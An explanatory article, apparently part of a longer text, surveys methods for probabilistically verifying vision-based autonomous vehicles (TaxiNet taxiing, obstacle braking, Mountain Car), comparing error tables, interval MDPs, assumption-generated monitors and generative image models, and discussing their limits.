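People who build aircraft and cars usually know which physical quantities matter, so they don't need a network to find the states. They can divide a few quantities, such as position and heading, into ranges and treat each combination of ranges as a state. Equations of motion then predict where the vehicle goes next. The camera and the neural network that reads its images are harder to model, and the methods below differ mainly in what they replace them with.

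### An aircraft with 15 physical states

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image, and a simple controller then steers the plane. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this system as a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM.

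They divided the plane's position, from 8 metres left of the line to 8 metres right, into five bands. They divided its heading, from −35 to 35 degrees, into three ranges. This gives 15 physical states, and the plane can reach 13 of them if it starts on the line heading straight. The PRISM model also stores the network's estimates, the steering action and a step counter. The paper doesn't give a total state count.

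A table of reading errors replaces both the camera and the network. It records how often the network reads each true value as each other value, based on 11,108 images. This is the table for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

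A second table gives the network's position estimates. When the plane is in the far right band, the network outputs "centre" 24 percent of the time, "right" or "far right" 76 percent, and never "left". At each step, the model draws a position and a heading from these tables, applies the controller's rule and moves the plane. The two safety properties are that the plane never leaves the taxiway and that it never turns more than 35 degrees from the line.

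Suppose the plane is in the far right band and heading right. Only a left turn is safe, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right exceeds the heading limit. The controller goes straight if it reads "right side, heading left" or "centre, heading straight". The probability of leaving the taxiway in the next step is therefore

0.76 × 0.107 + 0.24 × 0.377 = 0.172.

The controller turns right if it reads "centre, heading left", and the probability of that reading is 0.24 × 0.107, or 0.026. The plane's total probability of failing at the next step is about 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this simplification deliberately and note that a joint table would be more precise.

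They also tested a run-time guard, which uses rules about the activity of the network's neurons to flag images the network is likely to misread. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it stops. About 82 percent of the images passed. The network read the heading correctly on 76 percent of these, compared with 70 percent of all images. In the example above, the guard lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.172 to 0.111.

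Păsăreanu and colleagues show the overall failure probabilities as curves. The published model is small enough to recalculate them, for a plane that starts on the line heading straight:

| Steps | Leaves the taxiway | Leaves the taxiway, with guard | Turns too far | Turns too far, with guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

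Even with the guard, the modelled plane fails in more than a quarter of runs within 29 steps, so the analysis doesn't show that the system is safe.

The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability, at levels from 95 to 99 percent. FACT could not finish more than three steps within two hours, whereas PRISM needs less than 0.1 seconds for 29. Even for three steps, the researchers had to leave out readings that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 629 images from the far right band produced the reading "left", but the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a smaller test, including such readings barely changed the interval.

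### Bright and dark taxiways

The error table treats every image as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. To test how much this matters, Watson, Alur and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, 2025). The network read the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones.

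They made a separate table for each kind of lighting and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps. The plane had at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the line and heading straight, and they assumed the worst for the remaining 10 percent.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
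| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Lighting redrawn at every step | Lighting redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using a single table for all images. This result is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one.

Anything else that lasts longer than one step, such as dirt on the lens or a faded line, causes the same problem. Suppose a plane leaves the taxiway only after three wrong readings in a row, and 10 percent of readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, any three readings in a row are all wrong with probability 0.001. If instead a dirty lens makes every reading wrong in one run out of ten, the error table is the same but the probability is 0.1.

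The guard's small risk of stopping the plane also depends on the assumption that images fail the check independently. If each image has a 17.9 percent chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row is then about 3 in 100 million. On a dark taxiway, however, if one image fails, the next will probably fail for the same reason.

Watson and colleagues also give a bound for when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. It requires a set of starting distributions such that, from any of them, each stretch of driving fails with probability at most ε and the surviving runs end in a distribution from the same set. Then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. In a small example from the paper, ε is 0.15, so the bound for four stretches is 48 percent. The method still assumes that reading errors are independent within each stretch.

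### Intervals instead of exact error rates

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability, and the model checker computes the worst case within these ranges. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that a table of exact error rates can be too optimistic, because the number of images is limited and because the error rate can vary within a single state.

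Their example is a car that has to detect an obstacle and brake. In one test, they set the true detection rate to fall from 62 percent at 30 metres to 38 percent at 40 metres. If a single state covers this whole range, more data only narrows the confidence interval around the average of about 50 percent, so the interval eventually excludes the true rates at 30 and 40 metres.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widen the interval further. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it changes within each state. In this example, that adds about 24 percentage points on each side, giving a range of roughly 26 to 74 percent. The computed range for the car's safety then contained the simulated value at every state width they tried, whereas without the extra widening it did so only for very narrow states.

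The guarantee assumes that the detection rate varies no more within a state than the fitted curve does. The researchers report that this largely held in their tests, which included a real object detector in a driving simulator, but they leave a theoretical justification for later work. The ranges also reflect only the conditions in the data set, so the true rate on a foggy day could be outside them at every step.

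*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) added a way to measure whether the model still fits a new setting. In the paper's version of Mountain Car, an agent must build momentum to drive a car up a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and another chooses the action from this estimate and the true velocity. The researchers divided position and velocity into 1,008 tiles and recorded 100 images in each. The resulting interval MDP has about 23,000 transitions.

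Their guarantee has two levels. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true error rates. If they do, the car reaches its goal within 200 steps with probability at least 1 − β. The paper reports a probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting positions. In both, the car is already on the final slope, moving so fast that at that speed it would need only three or four steps to reach the goal, whereas in the standard version of the task it starts at rest in the valley.

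The stated confidence also seems too high for the model as a whole. The formula divides α among the 11 possible reading errors in a tile, but not among the 1,008 tiles. With α at 0.05, it allows about 50 tiles to have a wrong interval on average. The algorithm also creates intervals only for readings that occurred in the data, and a reading with a true probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not occurring in 100 images.

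To test the fit to a new setting, Peper and colleagues do the following in each tile:

1. Start with a belief that treats all possible reading rates as equally likely.
2. Update it with the readings from the new setting.
3. Draw many possible sets of rates from the updated belief.
4. Calculate the share of these sets that lie within the model's intervals.

The median share over all tiles is the confidence, written 1 − γ, that the old model fits the new setting. Higher confidence in the original data leads to wider intervals, which are more likely to fit a new setting but guarantee less safety.

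The researchers tried the test on a simulated agent that walks to a target using a noisy estimate of its location. In four repeats of the original setting, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten settings with a large constant error in the estimate, it was zero. They left out settings with smaller errors, where such a test would be most useful, because they could not establish whether the model still applied there. In Mountain Car, they tested only new data with the original noise level.

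The median might also hardly change when a problem affects fewer than half of the tiles, for example if a new camera position made the network fail only near the top of the hill. Using the lowest share instead would reveal the problem, but Peper and colleagues found that tiles with little data then make the result too low to be useful.

### Requirements for the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) asked which readings would keep the plane safe, instead of measuring how often the network is wrong. Their model contains only the controller and the plane's movement, and it allows the network to produce any reading at any time. An algorithm works backwards from the failures to find the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the readings that rules out every failure.

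With three position bands and three headings, there are nine readings. If the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and heading right, three readings are safe: "centre, heading right", "right side, heading straight" and "right side, heading right". All three make the controller turn left. Developers can use such a list to train and test the network, which then only has to avoid harmful mistakes.

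The algorithm can also produce a monitor that uses only the readings and stops the plane before an unsafe reading takes effect. With three bands, the model of the controller and plane has 99 states and the monitor has seven. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes about 82 seconds.

The monitor can protect the plane without observing its true position because the model's movements are completely predictable. Each reading determines a command and each command determines the next position, so the monitor can compute the plane's position from a known start. The number of monitor states fits this explanation, since the plane can reach all but two of the 303 combinations of 101 bands and three headings.

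The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about images, but it depends entirely on the model of the plane's movement. If the wheels slip, the monitor loses track of the plane and may let a dangerous reading through. The monitor also doesn't reduce the number of dangerous readings. In this model, it intervenes exactly when the next command would cause a failure. Using the measured error rates, the researchers found that the probability of an intervention approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

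### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another option is to keep the network and replace only the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, for a different network that steers a plane along a runway. To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers for everything else that varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

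Connecting the generator to the steering network gives one network with four inputs instead of an image. The researchers divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, which makes 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification algorithm bounds the steering angles the network can output for any position and heading in the cell and any allowed values of the two extra numbers. The equations of motion then use these bounds to give all the cells the plane might enter next.

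If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may include movements that can't happen. Planes on the runway with a reasonably small heading error turned out to be safe. If a plane starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

This result covers every sequence of images the generator can produce, including sequences in which the same misleading conditions last for the whole run. It contains no probabilities and doesn't assume that errors are independent.

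But it covers only those images. The generator learned from 10,000 flight simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues also made the problem manageable by shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, and by replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*).

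Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers real images by searching for the image it could produce that was closest to each training image. This can reveal gaps in what the generator learned, but not conditions missing from the training data, such as rain or dusk. After a first attempt at verification, they also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range. They report that coverage of the training images remained similar.

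*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that verifies systems by sampling, tested images outside this range by adding random noise to every pixel. The plane started 5 metres from the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees. It was required to have a 90 percent probability of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres, and it did not meet this requirement. The earlier guarantee did not cover such noise, so this result doesn't contradict it.

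Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this approach to a car that has to brake before an obstacle. They divided the range of initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues. A cell counts as unsafe if the car fails from at least one starting point in it with some generated images.

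| Images | Researchers | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale, from a GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, from the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from a new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result is for the less realistic images. On a scale where 1 means an identical image, the greyscale GAN reached a similarity of 0.449 to simulator images it had not seen in training, while the new colour generator reached 0.823. The new generator's extra inputs also represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the researchers can specify which conditions a result covers. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera, and they trained and tested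 the new one only on simulated images.

### Chosen states compared with learned ones

Except for the generator method, which works with continuous positions inside each cell, these methods use coarse states much as a learned latent model does, but people supply the states and the rules of movement. These rules can be wrong too. In the TaxiNet model, a plane that is heading right and goes straight always moves exactly one band to the right. But at the taxi speed of 5 metres per second that Katz and colleagues used, headings between 11.7 and 35 degrees give sideways speeds between 1.0 and 2.9 metres per second, so real planes in the same state would move quite differently. The interval MDPs and the generator method deal with this by allowing every next state that the equations permit.

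A learned latent model doesn't need equations of motion, and its transition loss comes from consecutive steps in the environment. An error table comes from separate images, so it can't show whether reading errors persist from one step to the next or whether the vehicle moves as the model predicts. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with complete runs.

Hand-chosen states also have advantages. Peper and colleagues could place the car in each tile and take 100 pictures, so rare situations received as much data as common ones. The results also apply directly to a given starting state, without the resets or the factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in the bounds for learned models. Because the table describes the network's output on images rather than the controller's behavior, engineers can change the controller and reuse the table, as long as the images in each state stay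 the same.

Choosing the states by hand requires a task that a few quantities can describe. Taxiing and braking each need two. In Ms. Pac-Man, if the player and four ghosts could each be in 100 places, there would be 10 billion combinations before counting the remaining dots.
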